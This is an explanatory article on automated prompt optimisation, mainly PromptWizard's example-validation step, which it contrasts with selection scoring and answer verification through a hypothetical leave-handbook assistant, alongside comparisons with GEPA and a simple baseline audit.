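# Automated prompt optimisation with reasoning examples and validation steps as a guard against hallucination

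## What prompt optimisation and hallucination are

Automated prompt optimisation is the use of a program to find wording that makes a language model do better on a task. The program, called a prompt optimiser, changes only the text that goes into the model, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. It usually uses a language model to write the new wordings. Some optimisers also write worked examples for the prompt, and a few check those examples. PromptWizard, from Microsoft Research India, does all of this. *PromptWizard* (Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) describes the check as a filter against incorrect examples and hallucinated reasoning. How well such a filter protects people who read the model's answers depends on what it checks and when.

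### What goes into a prompt

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It contains an instruction that states the task, and few-shot examples, which are sample questions with answers that show the model what kind of reply the author wants. The user's input comes after these and changes with every use.

Take an imaginary company that wants a tool to answer its employees' questions about leave. The instruction might be "Answer the question using only the handbook below". After it come the handbook's leave rules: two days of paid leave for each month worked in the calendar year, with at most five unused days carried into the next. Two or three sample questions and answers follow, and at the end stands whatever an employee has just typed, say "I started on 1 September. How many days do I get this year?" (The answer is eight.)

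Examples in a prompt can include a chain of thought, which is a set of reasoning steps written out before the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses an example about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot example would follow the question with only the answer, 11. The paper's version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is eleven. With eight such examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM model wrote similar steps for new problems and set a record on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. People wrote those eight examples by hand, but an optimiser can instead have a model write the question, reasoning and answer, producing a synthetic example.

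### Why wording changes results

A language model computes how likely each next piece of text is from the whole prompt, with no separate channel for the task description, so a change anywhere in the prompt can shift the answer.

Changing the wording of an instruction can change a model's accuracy considerably. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared instructions on GSM8K using Google's PaLM 2-L. With no instruction, the model solved 34.0% of the problems. "Let's think step by step" raised that to 71.8%, while a longer sentence asking for much the same thing reached only 58.8%. The best instruction they found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2%.

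A prompt's layout also affects accuracy. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character separating the examples, testing 30 in all. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 percentage points in three small open models. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", although the question mark was something of an outlier, since the average over all the characters was 69.3%. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on one classification task from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

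*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of this effect to rigid marking. A grading script that accepts an answer in only one form will fail a correct reply in another form, and a new prompt can easily change the form. When the study also had replies marked by an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output), average scores rose and the differences between prompts became small. Rigid marking may explain some of GPT-4o's collapse, since swapping "@" for "?" can hardly have removed what the model had learned about history or chemistry.

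Newer and larger models may also be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, though the evidence is mixed. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in fine-tuned models and where the prompt included examples. But Su and colleagues found a 70-billion-parameter Llama model no steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, reran two well-known instructions on an updated OpenAI model and found that the gap between their GSM8K scores had shrunk from 2.3 points to 0.6. They concluded that an optimiser that only paraphrases has less to gain on such a model, and that more specific edits are necessary.

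### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. Hallucinations are a practical problem because readers can't detect them from the style of the writing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with invented cases that they had believed were real.

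Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a smaller example. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. (Their explanation, in brief, is that training and grading reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.)

"Hallucination" covers different kinds of error that need different checks, and the leave tool could make all of them. For example, it might tell an employee that Christmas Day 2026 falls on a Saturday, when it falls on a Friday. This is a false statement about the world, and checking a calendar is enough to catch it.

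Now suppose it answers that staff get an extra day off on their birthday. This may be the company's practice, but the supplied handbook has no such rule and so does not support the answer. Someone can find this error only by comparing the answer with the handbook. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) call the Christmas error a factuality hallucination and the birthday error a faithfulness hallucination. Other authors define the categories differently, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that researchers are still working them out.

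A faulty reasoning step is harder to classify. Asked about the employee who started on 1 September, the tool might reply: "September is the ninth month, nine minus one is eight, so you have eight days." Every statement in that reply is true, but the reasoning is invalid and would give the wrong number to someone who started in June. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts such cases as "procedural hallucination". When Wei and colleagues read through 50 correct answers from one Google model, they found two in which the model had reached the right number by coincidence, an error that a grader checking only the final answer would miss.

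### The loop that optimisers share

Most prompt optimisers that use language models repeat the same loop. They propose some wordings, score each one on sample tasks and keep the best. *PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same description of most earlier methods that need no access to a model's internals.

Ye and colleagues write the goal as a formula. Let *D* be a set of sample tasks, each with an input *x* and a known right answer *y*. Let *M*(*x*; *p*) be the model's output when *x* comes with prompt *p*, and let *f* be the rule that marks this output against *y*. The optimiser looks for

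*p*\* = arg max over *p* of Σ *f*(*M*(*x*; *p*), *y*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*,

which is the prompt with the highest total mark. In the simplest case *f* gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. No program can try every possible *p*, and so it has to search.

In one of their set-ups, a model looks at some sample questions and answers and writes 30 starting prompts. In each of three rounds, the program takes the four best prompts so far and has a model write four new versions of each, usually after showing it some of the tasks on which that prompt failed. This produces 78 candidates in all. Rewrites often score below the prompt they came from, so the program can go back to a prompt from any earlier round.

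An LLM judge can replace exact matching as the marking rule where good answers vary in form. *REprompt* (2026) describes a method that needs no right answers, because a judge compares the outputs of two prompts and picks the better one. Under any rule, the loop optimises only what the rule measures. If *f* does not penalise an invented detail beside a correct answer, the search has no basis for rejecting prompts that produce one.

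The winning prompt's score also overstates how well it works. The program picked that prompt because it did well on particular tasks, and part of its lead is luck. Careful experiments therefore end with a test on held-out tasks, which were not used to write or choose the prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses half of its optimisation set to find failures and the other half to choose between rewrites, then uses a separate test set only once, at the end.

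### From APE to GEPA

Prompt optimisation programs differ mainly in what information they give the model that proposes prompts. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, which shows a model some questions and answers, has it guess the instruction behind them and keeps the guess that scores best. Further rounds helped little, since the top instruction tended to stay the same.

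*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced APO, also called ProTeGi, in which a model criticises the current prompt based on the errors it produced, then edits the prompt to address the criticism. OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the model earlier prompts together with their scores. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as OPRO, evolves a population of prompts along with the instructions for mutating them.

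*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) deals with software that chains several model calls, and puts most of the effort into finding good examples. PromptWizard works on the instruction and the examples in turn, and adds written reasoning and a check on that reasoning. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) has a model reflect in words on the record of each run.

### Three checks with one name

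Papers in this field use "validation" for at least two different steps, and a reader told that a tool validates its output may well think of yet another step.

Example validation checks the examples and reasoning that go into a prompt, once, while the prompt is being built. Suppose the leave tool's optimiser writes a synthetic example about an employee with seven unused days in December, and the reasoning concludes that all seven carry over, when the handbook allows only five. A second model call compares the example with the rules, finds the mistake and discards the example. PromptWizard does this kind of validation by having a language model check the examples for coherence and relevance. DSPy uses a similar but simpler test, keeping examples from its own runs only if the final output passes the metric.

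Selection scoring means marking candidate prompts on sample tasks to keep the best. Say the company's personnel department has answered 40 past questions, and the optimiser uses 20 of them to compare two instructions. The first produces 14 correct answers and the second 17, so the optimiser keeps the second. On the other 20 questions, the held-out test, it produces 16. Several papers use the word "validation" for one of these two steps. Ye and colleagues choose prompts on a set reserved "for validation", Agrawal and colleagues have a "validation set used for selection", and *GAAPO* (2025) describes a "validation phase" in APO that tests the chosen prompts on a separate set of tasks. None of these steps inspects the reasoning inside an example.

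The company now fixes the prompt and opens the tool to its staff. In March an employee asks whether days of illness during a holiday count against her leave. The handbook has no rule on this. The model replies that the company credits sick days back once it receives a doctor's note, which sounds reasonable but has no basis in the handbook. The faulty example is gone and the instruction did score 17 out of 20, but neither fact shows whether this reply is true.

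Answer verification checks each answer the model gives once it is in use. In this example, another program would search the handbook for a passage that supports the reply's claim, find none, and hold the reply back or pass the question to a person. *HAD* (2025) presents models that detect hallucinations in finished output and sort them into 11 fine-grained types. Verification adds work to every answer, and the checker can also be wrong.

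PromptWizard's published design has no answer verification stage. Agarwal and colleagues divide its work into prompt generation and inference. Prompt generation happens once and includes the validation step. During inference, the model applies the finished prompt to new inputs. The researchers also advise testing a prompt's responses before deployment, but this is again a test on samples. Better examples and a better instruction may well make invented answers rarer. However, example validation and selection scoring both finish before the employee types her question, so only answer verification checks the text she receives.

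## How PromptWizard builds a prompt, step by step

The user gives PromptWizard a description of the task, a first instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and a set of training items, which are sample questions with known answers. PromptWizard improves the instruction, picks examples, rewrites the examples and the instruction in turn, then adds reasoning to the examples and checks them. Finally, it adds keywords about the task and a description of the expert the model should imitate.

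One language model does all of this work. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 in their main experiments, and whichever model they chose proposed the instructions, answered the sample questions, criticised the results, wrote new examples and validated them. Each of these roles, which they call "components", is a call to the same model with a different template. The ValidateComponent, which is meant to catch hallucinated reasoning, is therefore the same model that wrote the reasoning. In one experiment, Llama-70B built the whole prompt and GPT-4 used it. The researchers also tried the much smaller Llama-3-8B as a builder and found that it struggled to write complex instructions.

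In the notes published with the program, Agarwal and colleagues also ask the user for a short function that extracts the final answer from the model's reply and compares it with the known one. The function can match numbers directly, but they recommend an LLM judge for answers in whole sentences. The score on a maths task therefore depends only on the final number, not on the steps before it.

### Refining the instruction

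The first stage changes only the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate it with GSM8K, where the starting instruction describes the problems as taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and ends with a request to think step by step.

The program begins by asking the model for variations of the instruction, called mutations. To get more than paraphrases, it includes "thinking styles" in the request, which are stock questions such as "How can I simplify the problem?" In each round the program draws three styles at random and asks for one new instruction per style. It makes this request three times with the same styles, which gives nine candidates. On GSM8K, the candidates included separate instructions to devise a step-by-step experiment, to simplify the problem, and to list ideas and apply them one at a time.

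The program then tries each candidate on five training items and discards any that scores 0.5 or less. With right-or-wrong marking, a candidate has to solve at least three of the five. Survivors can only score 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so ties for first place are likely, and luck plays a large part in which instruction wins.

Next, the model reads the winning instruction and the sample items, then writes a critique. In the GSM8K example, it wrote that the instruction did not require understanding the problem's context, was unclear about percentages and omitted time conversions, such as turning an hourly rate into a per-minute one. Microsoft's *Prompt Optimization using PromptWizard*, a practical exercise for developers, describes this feedback as both a list of errors and an analysis of why the prompt is lacking. The model then rewrites the instruction to fill the gaps. The new GSM8K version covers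 percentages and time conversions, and requires the solver to follow how a sequence of actions affects the final answer.

These are the kind of specific edits that Ye and colleagues thought newer models need. But the model's critique is only a possible explanation for its errors, and the algorithm doesn't test whether the missing mention of time conversions caused any of them.

Each round consists of mutation, scoring, critique and rewriting, and the program runs three rounds. In the published pseudocode, every round mutates the user's original instruction and overwrites the previous round's rewrite. Taken literally, this means the first two rounds have no effect on the result. It is probably a notation error, because the researchers describe the rounds in prose as building on each other. In a 2024 article for Microsoft, Akshay Nambi and Tanuja Ganu, two of the paper's authors, write that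 the instruction converges over three to five iterations.

More importantly, the program picks the highest-scoring of nine candidates, has the model rewrite it, and does not score the result. If the rounds do build on each other, the next round tests the rewritten instruction indirectly by scoring variations on it. The last round's rewrite moves on to the next stage without even that test. If it is worse than the instruction it replaced, the published algorithm cannot return to the earlier one, whereas the program of Ye and colleagues can.

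### Choosing examples from failures

Once the instruction is ready, the program looks for few-shot examples. It draws 25 training items at random and has the model answer them one after another using the new instruction. Items that the model gets wrong become examples. The search stops at five examples for GSM8K and three for Ethos, a dataset of online comments that the model has to classify as hate speech or not.

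Agarwal and colleagues reason that when the model fails a question, the prompt lacks some information, and that adding the question and its correct answer to the prompt provides that information. They call these "negative examples", but each is an ordinary worked question shown with its correct answer, not a wrong one.

When a prompt works well, there are few failures to use as examples. If the model already solves 90% of the items, 25 attempts will produce two or three failures on average, but a GSM8K prompt needs five examples. The pseudocode fills the remaining places with randomly chosen items, so about half of the examples may be random for a strong model on an easy task.

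Up to this point, every example is real, with its question and answer taken from the dataset. Human problem writers wrote the questions and answers in GSM8K.

### Replacing real examples with synthetic ones

In the next stage, the program improves the examples and the instruction in turn. Each round has four calls, in which the model criticises the current examples, writes new ones, criticises the instruction in light of the new examples, and rewrites the instruction.

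Agarwal and colleagues show how this changed one GSM8K problem. In the original, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats them all. The dataset's answer is 2 × 16 = 32 slices from the large pizzas plus 2 × 8 = 16 from the small ones, for a total of 48.

The model's critique described this example as simple and relatable, and suggested making it more complex, for instance with fractions or percentages. (The example may well have been one of the random additions, since GPT-4 is unlikely to fail a problem this easy.) The model then wrote a new problem. Albert buys a pizza cut into 8 slices, eats 3 and gives 2 to a friend. He buys another pizza cut into 12 slices and eats half of it. How many slices does he have left? The model's answer was 9 slices, 3 from the first pizza and 6 from the second.

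That answer is correct, and the new problem involves a fraction, as the critique suggested. But the model wrote the 9 itself, along with the question. The 48 came from a person, and the program could check any attempt at the original problem against it. If the model had forgotten the two slices for the friend, it would have answered 11, and nothing in the dataset would have revealed the mistake.

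In some tasks the model has to make up more than a question and an answer. PubMedQA consists of yes-or-no questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers, so a synthetic example needs an abstract too. One in the published prompt describes a study of how light and temperature affect the growth of algae, and reports a direct correlation. The abstract is invented, so it is not reliable evidence about algae, but the example can still show a sound way to read an abstract because the answer only has to follow from the text supplied.

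At the end of this stage, the program keeps only the synthetic examples. The paper's pseudocode and the templates in its appendix differ on how much the real examples influence them. In the pseudocode, the model writes each round's examples from the original real ones and the latest critique, which should limit drift. The appendix template for this step instead contains the previous synthetic examples and the current instruction, so an error in one round could pass into the next.

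At this stage, the critic may rate the new examples as better and the new instruction as clearer, but PromptWizard never runs either on training items to check whether accuracy has improved. It does not score the prompt later either. Between the last comparison with a known answer and the finished prompt, the model rewrites the instruction several times and replaces all of the examples. The researchers measured finished prompts on test sets in their experiments, but a user who wants the same assurance has to run a separate held-out test.

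Users can avoid synthetic examples. In their notes on the code, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying prompts with synthetic examples and prompts with real ones, and keeping whichever works better. Users without any training items can instead have the model generate a synthetic training set and optimise the prompt on that. The "known" answers used for scoring then also come from a model. A company with no record of past questions about leave could get a prompt this way, but a high score would mean only that the model's answers agreed with other model-written answers.

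### Writing the reasoning

The model next writes a chain of thought for each example, which so far has only a question and an answer. In one example from the published GSM8K prompt, Tim cycles 20 miles to work and 20 miles back five days a week, and takes a 200-mile ride at the weekend. He rides at 25 miles an hour, and the question is how long he spends cycling each week. The reasoning, in eight numbered steps, finds 40 miles a day and 200 miles over the working week, adds the weekend ride to make 400, and divides by 25 to get 16 hours. Some steps contain no arithmetic. The second, for instance, is only an observation that the problem involves a sequence of events.

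Users can turn reasoning off to get a shorter prompt, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it made a large difference on GSM8K.

In the pseudocode, the component that writes the reasoning receives each question together with its answer, so the model has the answer before it writes the explanation. This does no harm when the answer is correct, as with the pizza answer of 9. Had the answer been 11, the model could have detected the conflict while working through the slices, or it could have produced plausible steps ending in 11 by leaving out the friend or counting a slice twice. The next call is supposed to remove this sort of hallucinated reasoning.

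### The validation call

Agarwal and colleagues describe the ValidateComponent in just two sentences, and the only criteria they name are "coherence and relevance".

Relevance and coherence are weaker requirements than correctness. An example is relevant if it resembles the task, and coherent if its parts fit together. The faulty pizza example would be clearly relevant, and its steps might read smoothly. A capable model might still find the mistake by redoing the sum while judging coherence. This is quite likely for school arithmetic, since the question contains everything needed to work out the answer.

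Errors are harder to catch in the leave tool. The synthetic example that lets an employee carry over seven unused days is about leave, and its reasoning may be consistent. Only the handbook, which sets a limit of five, shows that it is wrong. In the pseudocode, the ValidateComponent receives only the examples and their reasoning, so the model can't check an example against the carry-over rule unless the example quotes it. Someone adapting PromptWizard to such a task would need to put the relevant passage into every example or add the handbook to the validation template.

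The published algorithm also does not specify what happens after a rejection. If a prompt should have five examples and the check removes one, the program could continue with four or request a replacement. The pseudocode has no step for writing a replacement, yet it shows the same number of examples after validation as before. For this check, the paper's list of settings gives only the number of calls, which is one. It includes no threshold for making the check stricter or more lenient.

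The model judges all of the examples together in a single call. For GSM8K, that is five problems with up to nine numbered steps each. Checking each example in its own call might make the filter more thorough and would add only four calls. Using a different model for the check might also make it more thorough, without adding any calls.

It's currently hard to tell how much effect the validation call has. In their ablations on GSM8K and Ethos, Agarwal and colleagues removed mutation and scoring, critique and rewriting, the intent and persona, and the reasoning, but not the validation call by itself. They also don't report how many examples it rejected. The claim that it filters out hallucinated reasoning therefore describes what it is meant to do and isn't based on a measurement of how well it works.

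### Task intent and expert persona

The last two calls use only the user's description of the task. One produces the task intent, a short list of keywords that should keep the model focused on what the task requires. For GSM8K the list is "Mathematical Reasoning, Multi-step Problem Solving, Basic Arithmetic Operations, Data Analysis, Solution Verification".

The other call writes an expert persona, which should make the model's replies more consistent. The GSM8K prompt describes the model as a patient mathematics educator with a knack for breaking down complex problems. For MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, the persona is a medical professional who has passed that exam. These descriptions are meant to set the style and subject of the model's replies, though they are untrue of a language model. In the ablation, removing both the intent and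 the persona lowered scores by less than one percentage point on each of the two datasets.

These additions come after validation, so the ValidateComponent doesn't check them. Neither does any other step.

### Counting the calls

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that building a prompt takes 69 calls to the model. They break this total down by stage, and only the first two stages check the model's output against known answers.

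| Stage | Calculation | Calls | Marks output against known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining the instruction | 3 × (9 + 5 + 1 + 1) | 48 | Yes |
| Choosing examples | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Rewriting examples and instruction in turn | 3 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) | 12 | No |
| Reasoning and validation | 1 + 1 | 2 | No |
| Task intent and expert persona | 1 + 1 | 2 | No |
| Total | | 69 | |

Refining the instruction takes about 70% of the calls. Validation takes one call out of 69, or about 1.4%.

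The total is approximate because the sum uses some values that differ from the paper's table of default settings. The sum uses three rounds for rewriting examples and instruction, but the table lists five. That change alone would require 20 calls instead of 12, raising the total to 77. The sum also uses 5 in each round of refining the instruction, where the table has 3, and 5 calls for choosing examples, where the table has 6. With all three of the table's values, the same formula gives 72.

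The total of 48 calls for refining the instruction makes sense only if the program puts several questions into one call. Trying nine candidates on five items each produces 45 answers per round, or 135 over three rounds, before the model writes any critiques. The program very likely does batch questions, since the notes on the code include a setting for the number of questions in a batch, and the published prompts include an instruction to answer "each of the questions separately".

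The figure of 69 calls was probably calculated rather than counted. The paper's cost comparison gives exactly 69 for each of 19 short language tasks, such as finding antonyms and sorting words, but a real count would probably vary because the search for failed items stops earlier on some tasks than on others. On the project's web page, Agarwal and colleagues list 80 calls for Ethos, 112 for the algebra problems of AQUARAT, 147 for GSM8K and 178 for SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems.

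Still, these numbers are all small for a prompt optimiser. DSPy needed 915 calls on GSM8K in the same comparison, and the paper estimates 18,600 per task for Promptbreeder. At the GPT-3.5 Turbo prices the researchers used, 69 calls cost about five cents. A run on the arithmetic datasets or the short language tasks took 20 to 30 minutes on average. At this price, a user could afford many more checks than the one in the published design.

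### The finished prompt in use

The finished GSM8K prompt has an instruction, five worked examples, the keywords, the persona and a note on the answer format. It is well over a thousand words long, but it is all in plain English, so a person can read it before using it, and five examples don't take long to check by hand. In their notes on the code, Agarwal and colleagues say that user supervision can help tune the prompt further. For the leave tool, someone from the personnel department would be well placed to notice an example with seven days carried over.

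Once the prompt is in use, each new question takes one call to the model, and the program runs no check on the reply.

However, the prompt itself may call for a check. The GSM8K instruction ends with a request to verify the answer against the original problem, and several of the worked examples include such a check. In Tim's case, the seventh step is a remark that 16 hours of cycling a week is reasonable, given the distances and the speed. In an example about a stamp collection, the last step is to compare the total with the sum of the three kinds of stamp. A model that imitates these examples will often finish with a similar line.

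Such a line can help if it leads the model to redo a calculation. But it is not answer verification, because the model writes it and the answer in the same call, from the same information, and the program passes on the reply whether or not the check was sound. In the leave tool, the model might state its invented rule about sick days and then claim to have verified it against the handbook, and the employee would receive both sentences.

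## Three views of what these pipelines achieve

Researchers disagree about what prompt optimisers achieve and why. Most of their developers believe that a model can make a prompt more reliable by studying its failures and rewriting it to prevent them, and that this costs little. Sceptics think much of the gain comes simply from trying many prompts and keeping the one that scores best. Others find optimisation useful but want the final check to lie outside the language model, a view compatible with either explanation of the gains.

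### Guided rewriting with feedback

Agarwal and colleagues argue that earlier optimisers search inefficiently. Promptbreeder, for example, varies its prompts without direct feedback on what went wrong. PromptWizard's critiques should direct each rewrite at a known weakness, so that it needs far fewer model calls.

The main test of PromptWizard used 19 short language tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and no examples in the prompt. PromptWizard had the best accuracy on 13 of them, including four ties. The nearest of its five competitors, Instinct, uses a neural network to predict which instructions will score well, and it came top on 8. Some of PromptWizard's leads were large. It counted objects correctly 60% of the time, while no competitor passed 36%. On antonyms it came last, with 56% against Instinct's 85%. PromptWizard was best on 16 tasks with one example in the prompt, and on 15 with GPT-4 in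 place of GPT-3.5.

PromptWizard had an advantage over APE because it starts with a description of the task, while APE has to infer the task from sample questions and answers.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 harder tasks, PromptWizard averaged 88.1%, compared with 75.0% for EvoPrompt, which evolves new prompts from old ones, and 71.9% for APE. Agarwal and colleagues left out the other competing methods to save money.

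The results on GSM8K suggest that weaker models gain most. Compared with an ordinary few-shot prompt with reasoning, PromptWizard raised GPT-4's score by 3.4 points (from 92.0% to 95.4%), GPT-3.5's by 18.5 (from 57.1% to 75.6%) and Llama-70B's by 33.4 (from 56.8% to 90.2%). The researchers cite a 2023 paper on Meta's Llama models for the ordinary prompt. If they also took that prompt's scores from the paper, part of the gain may come from newer versions of the models.

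The paper also gives two different GSM8K scores for GPT-3.5 with PromptWizard, 75.6% in one table and 90% in another. The second table's heading describes the 90% as a result without examples, which makes the difference harder to explain, since worked examples ought to raise the score. DSPy scored 78.2% in that comparison, so PromptWizard either beats it by almost 12 points or loses to it by 2.6, depending on which figure is right.

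Agarwal and colleagues also tested the system on GSM8K, adding one stage at a time. Refining the instruction alone gave 62%. Improving the instruction and synthetic examples together raised this to 88%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 95%. The full system reached only 90% with real examples instead of synthetic ones, which is the best evidence in the paper for letting a model write the examples. They don't name the model, but 95% matches GPT-4's result. If it was GPT-4, the refined instruction alone did far worse than an ordinary prompt with worked examples (92%), and the full system beat that prompt by about three points.

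Besides the number of calls, the case for low cost rests on using a cheaper model to build the prompt and working with fewer training items. A prompt that Llama-70B built for GPT-4 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, less than a point below the prompt GPT-4 built for itself. Cutting the training items from 25 to 5 lowered average accuracy over five datasets from 87.0% to 81.9%. The drop was 1.4 points on GSM8K but 10 on PubMedQA, where the answer has to follow from a supplied text. The leave tool is more like PubMedQA, so a company with only five answered questions might do noticeably worse than the average suggests.

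Agrawal and colleagues make a more general argument for feedback. A score of 0 shows almost nothing about why a system failed a task, but the text produced along the way often shows where it went wrong. Their optimiser, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), is meant for systems that chain several model calls, each with its own prompt. It uses the execution trace, which is the text the system produces while working, including its reasoning, tool calls and the tools' results. It also uses the evaluation trace, which is the text the grading program produces before reducing the result to a number, such as a compiler's error message. People can add their own explanations of why an answer was bad.

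In each iteration, GEPA picks a candidate from its pool and one of that candidate's prompts, then runs the system on a small batch of training tasks. A model reads the prompt, the traces and the scores, works out which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, and writes a new version. GEPA then reruns the same batch with the new prompt. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and scores it on a larger set of tasks. Otherwise, it drops the candidate. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the larger set. GEPA therefore tests every rewrite before keeping it, whereas PromptWizard never scores its last rewrites.

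"Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA chooses which candidate to revise next. Suppose the leave tool has three candidate prompts and ten test questions. Prompt A solves questions 1 to 8. Prompt B solves seven of those eight and no others. Prompt C solves only five questions, including 9 and 10, which A and B both get wrong. A program that always revises the highest-scoring prompt would work on A and ignore what C gets right. GEPA discards B, because A does at least as well on every question, and keeps A and C. It then chooses between them at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has or shares the top score, so A has 8 chances in 13 and C has 5.

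Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering multi-document questions, fact-checking, instruction-following, privacy and competition maths. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches for good combinations of instructions and examples, reached 58.7%. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, reached 48.9% after 24,000 rollouts per task (a rollout is one graded run of the system). GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts on average, and on one task it found its best prompt with only one thirty-fifth of the rollouts used by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on the AIME maths competition, at 38% to GEPA's 32%.

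GEPA's prompts contain only instructions, with no separately chosen examples, but some of the instructions are quite specific. One prompt, for a system that searches for documents twice, was originally a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version says to use the second search to look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. This is useful knowledge about the task, and the prompts probably don't just exploit one model's quirks, because those GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points.

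Two newer papers support the idea that the feedback matters. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a version of GEPA that adapts which feedback it uses. After half the usual number of rollouts on a dialogue task, its prompts beat ordinary GEPA's final prompts by 7.7 points, and by 5.2 points on services absent from training. The basic search was the same, so better-chosen feedback is a plausible cause. In two similar studies, its lead shrank as ordinary GEPA kept improving.

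*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 competition maths problems, a gain of 14 problems that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047). The improved prompt also cut the average response time by 30%. But the gain came partly from fixing the form of the answers, for instance by requiring exact values instead of decimals, so some of the 14 probably replaced answers that the grader had rejected for their form. This is useful to a company whose software reads the answers, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better.

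Prompt optimisers can also fail to improve on the starting prompt when the budget is small. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) describes a small-budget test in which GEPA and OPRO both returned the prompt they had started with, "You are a helpful assistant." MIPROv2 wrote a 60-word prompt that scored lower than the starting prompt.

### Trying many prompts and keeping the best

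Nearly all of these programs try several prompts and keep the best, so comparing the result with the unoptimised prompt can't show whether the feedback improved the prompts or the program simply had more attempts. The gain can still be real, because some prompts are better than others, but the feedback may have contributed little to it.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested this by removing everything except the attempts. The control program gives a model a few randomly chosen training examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It repeats this with new examples each time, but never gives the model information about which answers were wrong. The method is essentially APE, from 2022, and Chen presents it as a baseline for other optimisers, not as a new optimiser.

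With GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average accuracy exactly and used 55% fewer rollouts.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised (%) | GEPA (%) | Chen's control (%) | GEPA rollouts | Control rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer (fact-checking over several documents) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
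| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The averages are equal because differences on individual tasks cancel out. GEPA won clearly on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math, while the control won on HoVer and on the tasks that depend on following a precise rule. Chen's first HoVer run reached only 45.7% with 620 rollouts, so the table shows a longer run that used as many rollouts as GEPA. On the other five tasks, the control needed about a fifth as many rollouts as GEPA.

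More attempts can also make up for some of the missing feedback. When Chen gave the control six times as many rollouts on HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 mini's score rose to 63.7%, close to GEPA's 65.0%, but Qwen3-8B's score didn't improve. A written record of each step may be most helpful on HotpotQA, which involves several linked steps, because a final score can't show which step failed.

Detailed feedback can also make a prompt worse. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt was about four times as long as the control prompt and contained special exceptions drawn from the training tasks. Chen found that these exceptions didn't generalise to the test, where the control prompt's general rule for removing private details worked better.

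GEPA scored 61.1% in Chen's experiment and 65.2% in its original paper, on the same model and benchmarks. The unoptimised system also scored lower in Chen's experiment, so the gains were closer, at 10.9 and 12.2 points. Most results in this part of the audit come from single runs, and the two programs had different budgets. The exact tie is therefore partly luck, but it is still evidence against crediting GEPA's whole gain to reflection. In GEPA's own paper, the gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1 when Agrawal and colleagues kept reflection but replaced Pareto selection with always revising the leading prompt, so how a program chooses among prompts may matter as much as how it writes them.

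Chen ran a second audit on StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. A control without this training did equally well on text classification at about a third of the cost, but the trained version scored about two points higher on open-ended tasks and on MMLU. Chen recommends using the control as a baseline and concludes that the heavier optimisers still have advantages on some open-ended and reasoning-heavy tasks.

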